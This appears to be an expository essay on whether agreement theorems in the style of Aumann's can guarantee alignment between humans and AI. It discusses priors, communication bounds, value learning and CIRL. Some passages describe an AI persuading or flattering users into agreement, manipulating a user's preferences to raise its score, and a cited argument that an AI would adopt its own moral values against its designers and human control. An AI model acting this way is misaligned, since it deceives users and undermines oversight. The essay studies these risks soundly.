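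Suppose n is 1,000 and both have the number 500. In the first round, they wrongly agree on "different". Each learns only that the other does not have 1 or 1,000. That makes 2 and 999 the new ends of the range, and the next round rules those out in the same way. They agree on the wrong answer for 499 rounds and switch to "equal" in the 500th.

Charlie could have learned the answer from two bits, one from each agent saying whether its number is odd or even, because numbers that are at most one apart are equal exactly when both are odd or both are even. The agents never share this information under the agreement protocol, because they only announce which action looks best, and whether a number is odd or even doesn't affect that until late in the conversation.

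The structural conditions from earlier rule out such cases. Bedaywi and colleagues show that a version of weak learning for decisions implies that a short, good protocol exists. Suppose that whenever the best fixed action falls short of a perfect reward, one agent acting alone could make up at least half of the shortfall. Each round of announcements then at least halves the shortfall on average. With two actions to choose from, four rounds, or eight bits, bring the expected reward above 0.9. A short, good protocol can also exist without this weak learning condition, as in the odd-or-even game, which has a perfect two-bit protocol even though the agents can take hundreds of rounds to settle.

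### Finding a short conversation that works

Even if a short, good protocol exists, somebody still has to find it. If Alice sends only one bit, there are 2ⁿ possible rules for which observations mean 0 and which mean 1, far too many to try one by one.

Bedaywi and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids this search. It sorts Alice's possible observations into overlapping groups, and does the same for Bob's. Each agent sends one bit for each of their own groups to report whether their observation is in it, and Charlie picks the best action given those bits. The algorithm chooses the groups so that replacing each exact observation with its list of memberships hardly changes the average reward of any action, on any rectangle of observations. Alice and Bob don't announce opinions, and neither needs to hear from the other before sending their bits.

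If some protocol of CC bits achieves a given expected reward, this one gets within δ of it using on the order of

2^CC · min(m, 2^CC) / δ² bits.

The formula does not include n, the number of possible observations, but for CC = 3, two actions and δ = 0.1, it gives 1,600 bits before any constant factor. Even with a billion possible observations, Alice could send hers in 30 bits. The running time does grow with n, so in practice the algorithm needs an n small enough for a computer to list every observation. The result is more useful for showing how the amount of communication grows than as a protocol for a doctor and a diagnostic model.

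Bedaywi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee protocols that reach perfect decisions in fewer than about (2^CC)/4 bits, where CC is the fewest bits that could solve the problem. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The bound grows exponentially with CC, and is roughly 256 bits for a problem that ten bits could solve.

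The proof uses map colouring. Alice and Bob each receive a country. Their countries are either the same or share a border, and Charlie must say whether they are the same. If the map has a colouring in which neighbours always differ, Alice can send her country's colour and Bob can reply whether his matches. Any perfect protocol also yields a colouring, and a shorter protocol yields one with fewer colours. Finding colourings with few colours is known to be hard for general networks of borders, including ones that no flat map could have. The bound is for perfect decisions, so a fast algorithm might still get close to the best reward with fewer bits.

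### A person and an AI that agree quickly

Suppose an AI agent plans to free up disk space by deleting one of two folders. The agent knows which folder it would delete, and the user knows which one she still needs. If they only exchange estimates of how good the plan is, both say 1/2 and agree at once. If the agent had named the folder, the user would have known whether to stop the deletion.

This division of knowledge is probably common in alignment, because an AI may know more about what a plan would do, and a person more about which results would be bad. The two kinds of knowledge can be complements, in which case the substitutes condition fails. Nayebi's message counts concern agreement on the expected value of f, so a person and an AI could exchange that many messages and agree, but still be far from the value they would give f if they pooled what they know.

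The speed of an agreement also doesn't show how good it is. Two people who have read the same thermometer agree immediately and accurately, while two people who have each seen one coin flip agree just as fast and know nothing useful. The two pairs' announcements can look identical in a transcript, so an overseer would have to find out what each person knew but didn't mention to tell the cases apart.

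## Whether a theorem about beliefs covers values

A user and an AI agent may disagree about deleting a folder because they expect different results or because they want different ones. Aumann's theorem is about expectations. Using it for alignment requires treating a difference in what the two want as a difference in what they expect.

### From beliefs to values

The argument for applying the theorem to values starts by writing them as the objective f, which rates how good each state is. The person and the AI each know something about which state is true, so each can estimate the expected value of f. Agreeing about values then means agreeing about that estimate, so the bounds on the number of messages apply.

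Writing values as a function requires few mathematical assumptions. Any numerical scale on finitely many states can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and Nayebi allows a separate f for each task. Some people would deny that the good is a quantity. Bosworth and Taylor (2020), in *The Impossibility of a Bayesian Liberal?*, reply that agreement results also exist for beliefs without probabilities, so anyone who thinks qualitative values are exempt has to explain why.

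Nayebi makes a stronger assumption, that Alice and Rob estimate the same f. They can therefore disagree about which state is true, but not about how good a given state is. If Rob does not know what Alice wants, he must be uncertain about the state, so the state must include whatever determines how good an outcome is.

Suppose Rob proposes to book Alice on a night train, and the booking is bad only if the train will be late and Alice minds being late. Rob knows whether the train will be late, Alice knows whether she minds, and each gives even odds to the fact they don't know. Of the four possible states, f = 0 in the one where the booking is bad and f = 1 in the other three. Suppose the train will be late and Alice minds. She announces her expectation of f, which is 1/2. She would have announced 1 if she didn't mind, so Rob now knows that she minds and announces 0. Alice then moves to 0 as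 well. After two messages, they agree on a question that was partly about values.

Adding twenty yes-or-no preferences to the state multiplies D, the size of the state space, by about a million, but Aaronson's bound for agents with a common prior does not depend on D.

### Estimating what one person wants

In the train example, f measures how well the outcome suits Alice. What she wants is a fact about her, so Rob can be right or wrong about it, just as he can about the colour of a card. Nayebi similarly defines safety relative to a human's perspective instead of by an absolute standard. An agent can then treat preferences as latent variables, which are unobserved quantities it infers from what people say and do.

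The theorem applies here, but the conversation is one-sided if f depends only on what Alice wants. Her expectation of f is then its exact value, and nothing Rob says can change it. Once she announces it, Rob has the same number, so they agree after one message, however small ε and δ are. The limit of 1/(δε²) messages still holds, but it is far higher than necessary. Rob needs to speak only when f also depends on what it knows about the train.

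*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) builds this one-way flow into a game, called CIRL, in which a human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and the parameters θ describe what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, but both know the prior probabilities of its possible values. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot about θ and the robot a reason to learn.

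The definition assumes that the human knows what she wants, that this never changes, and that both players start with the same prior over it. It also assumes that the robot shares the human's reward from the start, so no one has to persuade the robot to pursue it. Nayebi translates the game into the agreement framework by taking R as f and the players' current expectations of the reward as their messages.

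Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the human's full knowledge of θ to make these games easier to solve. The earlier method searched through rules that assign the human an action for every possible θ. With five actions and ten possible values of θ, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, or nearly ten million. By avoiding that search, Malik and colleagues reduce the computation exponentially and can also relax the assumption that the human is rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the human chose actions that taught the robot about θ, and the robot interpreted them as teaching.

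Nayebi requires less of the human, who only has to recognise how good a given outcome is, not describe f. But in the analysis of agents with limited computing power, every agent, including the AI, must be able to evaluate f at any state. If the state includes Alice's preferences, Rob must be able to work out how she would rate a late train if she minds delays, and how she would rate it under any other preferences she might have. Rob is then unsure only which of these preferences she has. For a real AI, predicting how a person with given preferences would judge an unfamiliar outcome may be most of the difficulty, even if what people say and do is enough to reveal their values, which is uncertain.

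### Estimating what is morally right

Suppose instead that f measures how good an outcome really is, or what people would want if they had thought everything through. Alice can then be wrong about f too, and she may learn about it from Rob. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares this with mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial all reach the same result if the proof is correct. It argues that if there are objective moral values and an AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI's values will differ from people's only where people's values differ from the objective ones. According to the paper, such an AI will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want that, and those values may give AI systems a moral status that today's methods of control ignore. An AI could therefore reach this kind of agreement with an ideally rational human while acting against what most people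 want.

Agreement would not show that there was a moral truth to find. As Bosworth and Taylor point out, the theorem guarantees only that ideal Bayesians end up assigning the same probability to a moral claim, not that the claim is true or even has substance. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) considers what happens if people build an AI to discover moral facts and there are none, or none that anyone can know. The AI either finds nothing to guide it or mistakes arbitrary moral claims for facts. If it settles on the Golden Rule, for instance, it may use that rule to resolve conflicts between people in ways they do not want. It might still act as people would like, but the paper considers this approach riskier than not assuming there are moral facts to find.

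The agents would also need a common prior over moral truth. That prior would have to specify how likely each moral view is before any evidence comes in, and how likely people would be to feel that lying is wrong if it were in fact permissible. It is hard to see what would fix those numbers, or make them the same for a person and an AI.

Aaronson lists ambiguity among the reasons people might give for why Aumann's theorem doesn't apply, with claims about beauty and morality as examples. But agents with a common prior are still covered by the theorem, because they start with the same probabilities for every reading of an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing the evidence. This is a very strong assumption. Suppose "fair" could mean equal shares or shares in proportion to work. The agents would agree on how likely each meaning was, and could treat each use of the word as evidence of what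 the speaker meant. Even then, Alice and Bob could agree that she means equal shares and he means shares in proportion to work, and still call different divisions fair.

### Whether people can rationally disagree about the good

Bosworth and Taylor raise this question about political liberalism, the view of the philosopher John Rawls and others that reasonable people can keep disagreeing about the good life while agreeing on fair rules for living together. Aumann's theorem appears to rule out such disagreement among ideally rational people, who should first come to agree on what the good life is.

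Bosworth and Taylor consider the usual excuses for disagreement: different priors, the effort of communicating, insincere or vague reports, and the possibility that moral claims are neither true nor false. They argue that if any of these excuses disagreement about the good life, it also excuses disagreement about justice. On priors, they follow Robin Hanson, who argued that rational people with different priors must also disagree about where those priors came from. Someone who learns that a moral conviction came from their upbringing needs a reason to think their upbringing was more likely to lead to the truth than other people's.

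The solution they accept is that basic values may be *indexical*, meaning that their content depends on who is speaking. If Bosworth tells a friend abroad "I live in the United Kingdom", the friend learns where Bosworth lives, but it would be absurd for the friend to conclude "I live in the United Kingdom" too. The friend can believe Bosworth completely without adopting the belief. On this view, "pain is bad" works the same way.

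They treat values this way because justifications run out. A recession is bad because it causes unemployment, and unemployment is bad because it makes people less satisfied with their lives. If someone then asks why satisfaction is good, the only answer left is that it just is. They think justifications also run out when somebody keeps asking how you know that *you* are the person speaking. Two ideal Bayesians may therefore agree to disagree about whether pain is bad, but not about whether unemployment causes pain.

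The comparison shows that the theorem would not apply to indexical values, but it only weakly supports the idea that values are indexical. Proofs in arithmetic also rest on axioms, but arithmetic does not depend on who is speaking. Bosworth and Taylor themselves think that only a small minority of people hold their values indexically. A Christian, for example, will usually think that a Muslim's faith is mistaken rather than right for the Muslim.

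If values are indexical, Rob can still learn that *Alice* counts pain as bad. This is an ordinary fact about Alice, and the two can agree on it whatever Rob himself counts as bad.

### Identical beliefs and opposite aims

Now give each agent its own utility function, which measures how much that agent wants each state. Suppose that, in the four-card game, Alice rates red cards 1 and black cards 0, and Rob does the opposite. Before anyone looks, both have an expected rating of 1/2. Then they turn over the 1, which is red, so Alice's rating becomes 1 and Rob's becomes 0. They now have identical beliefs and know everything about the card, so neither has anything left to tell the other. But learning the facts has moved their ratings from equal to as far apart as the scale allows.

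Aumann's proof fails here because it requires both opinions to equal the same average. Alice's opinion is the average of her utility over the states in P, the set that the common-knowledge construction produces, while Rob's is the average of his own utility over those states. The theorem still applies to each utility function separately, so the two will agree on how good an outcome is for Alice and how good it is for Rob. That may help them bargain, but it does not give them a common aim, however many messages they exchange.

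In *Agreeing to Disagree Politically*, Taylor and Bosworth (2020) accept that perfectly rational people can differ in their values. A manufacturer and a consumer can agree on every effect of a tariff and still prefer different policies. To get agreement on policy, Taylor and Bosworth add a second kind of impartiality, which requires people in public debate to give no extra weight to their values merely because they are their own. Everyone then faces the same question of which policy is the fairest compromise between the values people actually hold. This requirement mostly deals with the differences in values that Aumann's theorem does not cover. It is a strange requirement for an AI assistant, which should serve its user's aims rather than seek a fair compromise between those aims and its own.

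Nayebi's criterion contains a single f, so the model does not cover an AI with different aims, even as a case in which agreement takes longer. Nayebi defends the model as a best case, arguing that if alignment is hard even for rational agents who cooperate, it can only be harder in practice. That argument supports treating the lower bounds as warnings, but it does not show that the upper bounds will hold in practice, because they require the agents to share an objective already.

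### Knowing a value without adopting it

Rob may know exactly what Alice wants and still not care. Aaronson makes a similar point about priors, distinguishing between "empathizing with someone else's perspective and adopting it". Alice can calculate what she would expect if she had Bob's prior, without wanting to adopt that expectation. Aaronson quotes the lawyer Clarence Darrow, who was glad he didn't like spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he hated it.

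*Desire Beyond Belief* describes a dispute among philosophers over whether beliefs can rationally require desires. Followers of David Hume say that no belief does, while some of their opponents say that believing something is good requires desiring it. If those opponents are right, agreeing with a human about what is good might also lead the AI to want it.

David Lewis turned the opponents' view into a formula, V(A) = P(Å). V(A) is how strongly a person desires A, and P(Å) is the probability that the person gives to Å, the claim that A is good. Lewis then argued that no rational person could always satisfy it. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) reconstructs the argument in these steps:

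1. Learning that A is true does not change how strongly one desires A.
2. By the formula, learning that A is true therefore does not change the probability that A is good either, so A and Å are independent.
3. This independence cannot survive all learning. Let A be "Alice takes the job", and let A and Å be independent, each with probability 1/2. If Alice learns that at least one of them is true, three equally likely cases remain. The probability of Å is now 2/3, but given A it is still 1/2.

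*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* rejects step 1. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used, V measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Learning something already certain tells you nothing new, so as A becomes more probable, V(A) gets closer to the value of learning a trivial truth, such as that it will either rain or not rain. Learning that A is true can therefore change V(A). *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* offers other ways to avoid the conclusion, including a version of causal decision theory, which rates acts by what they would bring about.

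However, rejecting step 1 does not save the simple formula, because *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives a separate counterexample to it. A better alternative is the related thesis in Broome's (1991) *Desire, belief and expectation* that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness. Broome says that both followers and opponents of Hume should accept this thesis. It is consistent with decision theory, and expected goodness is the kind of quantity that Alice and Rob are supposed to agree on.

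But this only helps if "good" means the same thing for both of them. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* notes that one may read it as "satisfies this agent's own desires". Rob could then satisfy Broome's thesis while knowing what is good for Alice and wanting something else. The thesis also describes what rationality requires, and people often want things they believe are bad. The theory of agreement doesn't show that training an AI would make it meet this requirement. CIRL avoids the problem by giving the robot the human's reward, which is what alignment is supposed to achieve.

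### Whether the AI comes round to the human or the human to the AI

If Alice rates a plan at 0.2 and Rob rates it at 0.9, they disagree by 0.7. They would meet Nayebi's criterion if Rob came down to 0.2 or if Alice went up to 0.9. The criterion measures only the distance between the two ratings, so an AI could meet it either by learning people's views or by persuading them to adopt its own.

Nayebi replies that the human has a reason to cooperate because the AI is to align on a function that the human "already internally prefers". If f really is Alice's preference, she may be right to go up to 0.9, because Rob may know that the plan will serve her better than she thinks. For example, she might expect a train to be late when Rob knows it will be on time.

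The reply works as long as f stays fixed as Alice's preference and both agents behave as modeled. But it relies on the definition of f, which cannot be inferred from the ratings. Someone who sees only that Alice's rating has moved from 0.2 to 0.9 cannot tell whether she learned something about the plan or gave in to a persuasive or flattering AI. Requiring Rob's estimate to be close to the true value of f would remove the symmetry, but that would be a requirement of accuracy rather than agreement.

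### When the conversation changes the preference

So far we have assumed that Alice has a preference before Rob asks about it. Psychologists use the term *constructed preferences* for those that people work out while being asked, so that the wording of the question or the options offered can affect the answer. If Alice has never considered how much delay she would accept for a cheaper ticket, there may be no θ for Rob to discover until they have talked about it.

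Changes in values during the exchange undermine the proof that disagreement runs out, which relies on Bayesians being unable to foresee which way their own estimates will move. Alice may well foresee that an afternoon with a car salesman will make her want a car that she does not want now. That gives her no reason to want it in advance, because her later rating will be of a different f. If f can change between messages, the estimates no longer concern one quantity, and each change can open a new disagreement.

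*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a formal model for such cases, the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and one reward function. The dynamic version has a family of reward functions, one for each θ, and the AI's actions can change which θ the person has. The same event can therefore be good by one of a person's reward functions and bad by another.

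If Rob's talk makes Alice stop minding delays, the late train is a failure by her old preference and a success by her new one. An AI scored on her final rating can raise its score by finding a better train or by changing what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows that existing alignment methods may systematically reward this kind of questionable influence. CIRL excludes such changes in preference by definition, because its θ is static.

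Defining f by what Alice wanted before the conversation would make it a fixed quantity again, and the theorem would apply. But Rob would then have to ignore any improvement in her views, including changes of mind she endorses. Defining f by what she would want after ideal reflection avoids this problem, but only if there is a fact about where that reflection would end.

Even an honest exchange of facts can change what people value for its own sake. Bosworth and Taylor imagine somebody who has read John Stuart Mill and values autonomy because it makes people happy. Other ideally rational people then convince this person that autonomy does not always make people happy. Bosworth and Taylor see nothing irrational in the person now valuing autonomy for itself, alongside happiness. The parties would then agree on the facts about autonomy but have a new disagreement about values, which the same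 evidence could not resolve.

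## What happens when starting beliefs or the meaning of messages differ

Aumann's theorem requires Alice and Rob to have the same prior, even if they estimate the same unchanging f. Each must also know what the other's announcements imply. If either condition fails, they may disagree forever, or agree only because one has misunderstood the other.

### A disagreement that talking cannot end

Suppose a plan is either good (f = 1) or bad (f = 0). Alice's prior probability that it is good is 0.9, and Rob's is 0.1. Neither has any private information, and each knows the other's prior. Alice announces 0.9. She would have announced 0.9 whether the plan was good or bad, so Rob learns nothing from it. He announces 0.1, and Alice learns nothing for the same reason. Their opinions are now common knowledge but still differ by 0.8, and no further message can change them.

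Aumann's proof requires both opinions to equal the same average of f. Here, Alice and Rob weight the states by different priors, so their averages differ even though both calculate correctly.

Two agents with different priors could still disagree after telling each other everything they knew. They would consider the same set of states possible, but each would average f over that set using their own prior. Full disclosure therefore guarantees agreement between agents with arbitrary priors only if it determines the value of f.

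Alice and Rob may still disagree after announcing their opinions, even when their pooled information would settle the question. Let f be 1 if their two private coin flips differ, as before, but suppose Alice thinks the flips differ with probability 0.9, whichever way her own coin lands, and Rob thinks they differ with probability 0.1, whichever way his lands. Alice will always say 0.9 and Rob 0.1, so neither reveals a flip, and their opinions stay 0.8 apart.

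New evidence can bring Alice and Rob closer to agreement. Suppose they run tests on the plan and agree that a favourable result is twice as likely if the plan is good. After seven favourable results in a row, Alice's probability that the plan is good is above 0.99 and Rob's is about 0.93, so they agree to within 0.1. Collina and colleagues' agreement protocols also use actual outcomes, by requiring calibration instead of a common prior. If many such plans came up, and Alice always said 0.9 while Rob always said 0.1, at most one of them could be calibrated. But for values, this requires somebody to observe how good each plan turned out to be.

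### Whether rational agents should share a prior

John Harsanyi assumed a common prior in his 1967–68 work on games whose players know different things. In 1987, Aumann wrote that nearly all the economic literature on such situations did the same, according to Hellman and Samet's *How common are common priors?* (2012). The usual defence, known as the Harsanyi doctrine, is that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Davis and Dixon-Luinenburg add in *Common Priors* that it would be strange if rational beliefs depended on seemingly arbitrary features an agent started with.

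Economists also have a practical reason to assume common priors. If modellers can give each agent any prior, they can produce almost any outcome, so the model predicts very little. This explains why the assumption is popular, but it isn't evidence that a particular person and AI share a prior.

Stephen Morris (1995) and Faruk Gul (1998) made the best-known theoretical arguments against assuming that agents share a prior. Morris argued that a person's probabilities can be consistent with one another, as rationality requires, without matching anyone else's. Gul objected that in many situations there was never a time before the agents had learned anything, so the prior is something the modeller made up, and it is unclear what it would mean for the agents to share it. Aumann replied to Gul in the same year, defending the principle that differences in probabilities should reflect differences in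 information.

A theorem about betting partly answers Gul's objection by expressing the common prior assumption in terms of present beliefs alone. If there are finitely many states, the agents' beliefs fit a common prior exactly when there is no bet that every agent expects to profit from in every state. Alice and Rob fail this test because each expects to gain 80 cents if Rob pays Alice a dollar when the plan is good and she pays him a dollar when it is bad. But the theorem does not show that rational agents must pass the test, so it does not answer Morris's objection.

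Aaronson asks what could have made two people's priors differ. If the answer is that they had different kindergarten teachers, then they had the same prior before they met those teachers and have learned different things since. The same argument applies to every earlier influence, until only their genes differ. Aaronson then asks how confident you should be in an opinion if you know that different genes would have given you the opposite one.

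Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, makes this argument formal. Standard models cannot represent uncertainty about where a prior came from, because each agent's prior is the same in every state. Hanson therefore adds an earlier stage, at which the agents do not yet know who will get which prior. Their beliefs at that stage are called *pre-priors*. An agent is *pre-rational* if, for every event E,

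pre-prior probability of E, given who gets which prior = probability of E under the prior that the agent gets.

Suppose a coin toss decides which of Alice and Rob gets the 0.9 prior and which gets the 0.1 prior. To be pre-rational, Alice must think before the toss that the plan is probably good if she gets the 0.9 prior and probably bad if she gets the 0.1 prior. So she must believe the toss is connected to the plan's quality. Rob must believe this too, but with heads and tails reversed. If both accept that it is an ordinary coin, they cannot both be pre-rational and end up with different priors.

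A pre-rational agent whose prior differs from other people's has to believe something that Hanson sums up, in the blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, as "my prior had special origins". That is hard to believe of a prior inherited genetically, since other people got theirs the same way. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Tyler Cowen and Hanson apply similar reasoning to everyday arguments. They suspect that many disagreements are dishonest, because people trust their own reasoning over other people's while criticising others for doing the same.

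*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes the argument for pre-rationality as interesting but "not clearly right". One objection is that every chain of justification stops somewhere, so discovering that an imperfect process produced your prior is not by itself a reason to abandon it. You would have to use some prior to judge that process.

The argument is also weaker for a person and an AI than for two people. If f measures what Alice wants, her prior about f may really have had special origins, because the same upbringing shaped both her wants and her expectations about them. Rob's prior came from a training process that may not have tracked what Alice wants. Hanson's condition could then allow the two priors to differ, and Rob could reasonably defer to hers. Alice has no such advantage on factual questions, such as whether a train will be late.

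### Priors that are nearly the same

In *Almost Common Priors* (2013), Ziv Hellman introduces *prior distance* to measure how far agents are from having a common prior. Many different priors can lead to the same present opinions, so each agent has a set of possible priors. The distance between two priors is the sum of their absolute differences over all the states. Hellman selects one prior from each agent's set, and one compromise prior, so that the total distance from the selected priors to the compromise is as small as possible. The prior distance is this total divided by the number of agents.

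In the two-state example, each agent has only one possible prior. The two priors differ by 0.8 on "good" and by 0.8 on "bad", for a total of 1.6. Dividing by the number of agents, two, gives 0.8. Nayebi uses the same measure without the division, so ν is 1.6 for this pair.

Hellman proves that if two agents' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities differ by at most the prior distance. Alice's and Rob's differ by exactly that much. If the distance were 0.05, they could still get stuck five percentage points apart, so no protocol could guarantee agreement to within 0.01. The distance also limits betting. If it is one in a billion, two people can both be sure of an expected gain of more than a cent only if at least ten million dollars is at stake.

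The agents' actual starting beliefs may matter less than they seem to. In one of Hellman's examples, two players have clearly different priors over eight states. Each player then learns which of several groups contains the true state. They had disagreed about how likely the groups were, but both treated the states within any one group as equally likely. Their new beliefs therefore fit a common prior that gives all eight states the same probability, so the prior distance is zero.

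A small distance can also be misleading, because it gives little weight to rare situations. Suppose Alice and Rob agree that there is a 1% chance of an emergency and that the plan matters only in an emergency. If there is one, Alice is 90% sure that the plan will work, and Rob is 10% sure. Their prior distance is only 0.008, but if both see that there is an emergency, they are 0.8 apart. Hellman proves that further information can never increase the prior distance, but this is true only of the state space as a whole. In this example, the distance falls to zero when both learn whether there is an emergency, because a common prior that rules out emergencies would fit the opinions they hold in all the other cases. They would still be 0.8 apart in an emergency.

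Enough learning eventually produces a common prior. Hellman shows that two agents with c cells between them need at most D − c + 1 further splits of those cells, however far apart their priors are. In the two-state example, D and c are both 2, so one split is enough. But that split requires one of the agents to learn whether the plan is good, which neither can find out from the other.

This causes a problem for Nayebi's analysis, which does not assume a common prior. Nayebi has the agents talk until their opinions fit a common prior, and then continue with Aaronson's protocol. The proof relies on a lemma that as long as the agents disagree, some message will soon surprise one of them and split a cell. The lemma is true with a common prior, but the two-state example is a counterexample without one, because Alice and Rob disagree and no message ever splits a cell.

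Nayebi's upper bound on the number of messages therefore does not hold for all priors. It would need a further assumption, for example that the conversation provides the missing splits. The general lower bound does not use this lemma.

### What a conversation reveals about the priors

Whether opinions can fit a common prior depends on which states each party can tell apart. In the four-card game, Alice's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. Both have a view on how likely card 1 is compared with card 2. A common prior has to match both views, so none exists if Alice thinks the two cards are equally likely and Bob thinks card 1 is even slightly more likely.

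If Bob can recognise the 1 as well as the 4, his cells are {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. Only Alice compares card 1 with card 2, only Bob compares 2 with 3, and only Alice compares 3 with 4. Whatever these comparisons are, they can be linked into a single prior. Hellman and Samet call such partitions *tight*. They prove that, with finitely many states, every set of beliefs fits a common prior if the partitions are tight, and almost none do otherwise.

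Partitions are never tight if every combination of what Alice and Rob might have learned is possible. For instance, if Alice could like or dislike delays and the train could be late or on time, there are four combinations. A common prior then requires their beliefs to match exactly, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, give a test for a common prior that requires only a record of what two agents say. The agents announce their probabilities simultaneously in every round, forever. If they have a common prior, they are in effect one person with two sets of information, so someone who listened to Alice in odd rounds and Rob in even rounds should hear a sequence that a single learner could have produced. A single learner's opinion moves by a finite total amount, except in histories with probability zero.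 In the two-state example, the listener would hear 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and so on without end, which fails the test because the total movement is infinite.

If each agent's own announcements pass this test and stay clear of 0 and 1, the exchange fits a common prior exactly when the gaps between the two agents' announcements add up to a finite number. A gap that starts at 0.8 and halves every round fits, because the total is 1.6. A constant gap of 0.8 rules out a common prior, because the total grows without limit. So does a gap of 0.8 divided by the round number, because its total also grows without limit even though the gap shrinks toward 0.

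The test can rule out a common prior but never confirm one, because agents with different priors could produce the same announcements. It also requires the whole infinite exchange, because even if one agent announces 0.9 and the other 0.1 for a million rounds, they could still share a prior.

### Whether a model trained on human text shares a human's prior

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi suggests that the prior distance may be small for models trained on human data. This is plausible for many beliefs people take for granted, such as that dropped plates break and that most people dislike pain. But human data comes from many people, who disagree about other things. If half of all writers would give a plan a 0.9 probability of working and the other half 0.1, a model that matched the average would assign 0.5, and its prior distance from every writer would be 0.4.

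A model can often work out from a conversation what kind of person Alice is and predict that she will say 0.9. But that is a belief about Alice's opinion, and the model may still give the plan itself a probability of 0.5. Text also mostly records what people concluded after learning things, so a model could reproduce those conclusions without having the priors behind them.

Surveys provide some indirect evidence of how far apart human and AI priors are. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion polls with those of American demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and it persisted when they prompted the models to answer as members of a particular group. Those models are now several generations old. Poll answers also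 depend on information and values as well as priors, so the study does not measure the distance between priors alone.

Choices are no easier to interpret. Hanson points out that expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so raising one and lowering the other can leave every decision unchanged. Someone who would pay up to $10 to insure against a late train may think there is a 10% chance of a delay that would cost them $100, or a 50% chance of one that would cost them $20. A model trained only on such choices could predict them perfectly even with the wrong prior and values.

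A model's prior could also closely match people's priors on ordinary questions but differ greatly from them in rare situations, as in the emergency example. People have written little about situations nobody has faced yet, so training data does less to align the model's prior with theirs in those cases.

### Knowing how to read the other's messages

Nayebi drops the common prior but still assumes that all the information partitions are common knowledge. Bob needs this knowledge to work out which cards would have led Alice to say 1/2. In a 2026 talk, Nayebi lists "Common knowledge (not common priors!)" among the framework's underlying ideas.

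Suppose the card is the 2, which is black. Alice has learned that it is low, but Bob wrongly believes she has learned whether it is odd or even. She says 1/2, which would be her answer in any case. Bob says 1/3, which tells her that the card is not the 4, and she says 1/2 again. Bob reasons that if the card were even, she would now know it was the 2 and would say 0. He concludes that it is the 1 or the 3 and changes his answer to 1/2.

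They now agree, and nothing either says will reveal a problem. But the card is the 2, and Bob is certain that it isn't. If somebody asked them how likely the 2 was, Alice would say 1/2 and Bob would say 0. Agreement on one question therefore doesn't show that they have understood each other.

If each state also describes what each agent learns, as Aumann proposed, Bob might give equal probabilities to the two kinds of information Alice could have. He would still end up giving red a probability of 1/2, but he would not rule out the 2. The common prior then has to cover how agents learn things as well as the cards. Assuming known partitions is therefore much easier if the agents already share a prior.

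Aaronson also points out that Alice would seem to need a larger brain than Bob's to model every state his brain could be in, including his model of her, and that Bob would likewise seem to need a larger brain than Alice's. Aaronson leaves this puzzle unresolved, but notes that only a small part of what each knows is likely to matter for any one topic. With an AI, even that part may be hard to identify, because a user seldom knows which of the model's training texts influenced an answer.

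Communication between parties with different priors can take only a few extra bits. In 2011, Brendan Juba, Adam Kalai, Sanjeev Khanna and Madhu Sudan studied a speaker who has to tell a listener which of many items is the right one. They share a dictionary that gives each item a long random string of bits, but their probabilities for any item may differ by a factor of up to α. The speaker sends the start of the right item's string, and the listener picks the item it considers most likely among those whose strings begin that way. To make sure the listener picks the right item, the speaker must send enough bits to exclude every item that the listener might consider more likely. This takes about 2 log₂ α more bits than if they had the same prior, or four more bits when α is 4.

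Alice and Rob's priors differ by a factor of nine, so if Alice had seen that the plan was good, she could have told Rob using about six extra bits. In the original example, their different priors keep them in disagreement because neither has any information to share.

Two parties without a shared dictionary can need far more messages. Oded Goldreich, Juba and Sudan studied communication between parties who have a goal but start without a common language. One party can try different interpretations until one works, provided it can tell whether it is making progress. In the worst case, the other party responds only to a particular password. Finding a 20-bit password may take about a million attempts, and each additional bit doubles that number.

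This matters for learning values because Nayebi allows ratings and safety flags as messages. One person may give four stars to any answer that isn't harmful, while another gives them only to excellent answers. An AI that doesn't know what a person means by four stars can't find out by checking whether its own ratings match theirs, because it could give the same rating for a different reason. It would have to ask about other cases or see what the person does with the answer.

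## The cost of agreeing on many objectives at once

So far, Alice and Rob have had one thing to agree on, but developers want an AI assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless at the same time, and they collect ratings from many people. *⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement* (Nayebi, 2025) covers this case with a framework of the same name, which has M objectives and N agents, some human and some AI. Nayebi describes the framework as a generalisation of Aumann's theorem that does not assume common priors. Nayebi uses it to derive formulas for how much communication agreement takes, and concludes from them that aligning an AI to all human values is intractable.

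### What the agents have to agree on

Nayebi illustrates the framework with the way developers now train language models on human feedback. The objectives are helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy, so M = 5. The agents are human raters and AI systems. A state is a prompt, or a whole sequence of actions with a record of the tools the AI used. Rare hazards enlarge the state space because each needs its own states.

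Each objective j has its own state space, its own function f_j from states to numbers between 0 and 1, and its own tolerances. Each agent has its own prior for each objective. The agents have reached agreement when, for every objective j and every pair of agents i and k,

|agent i's expected value of f_j − agent k's expected value of f_j| ≤ ε_j

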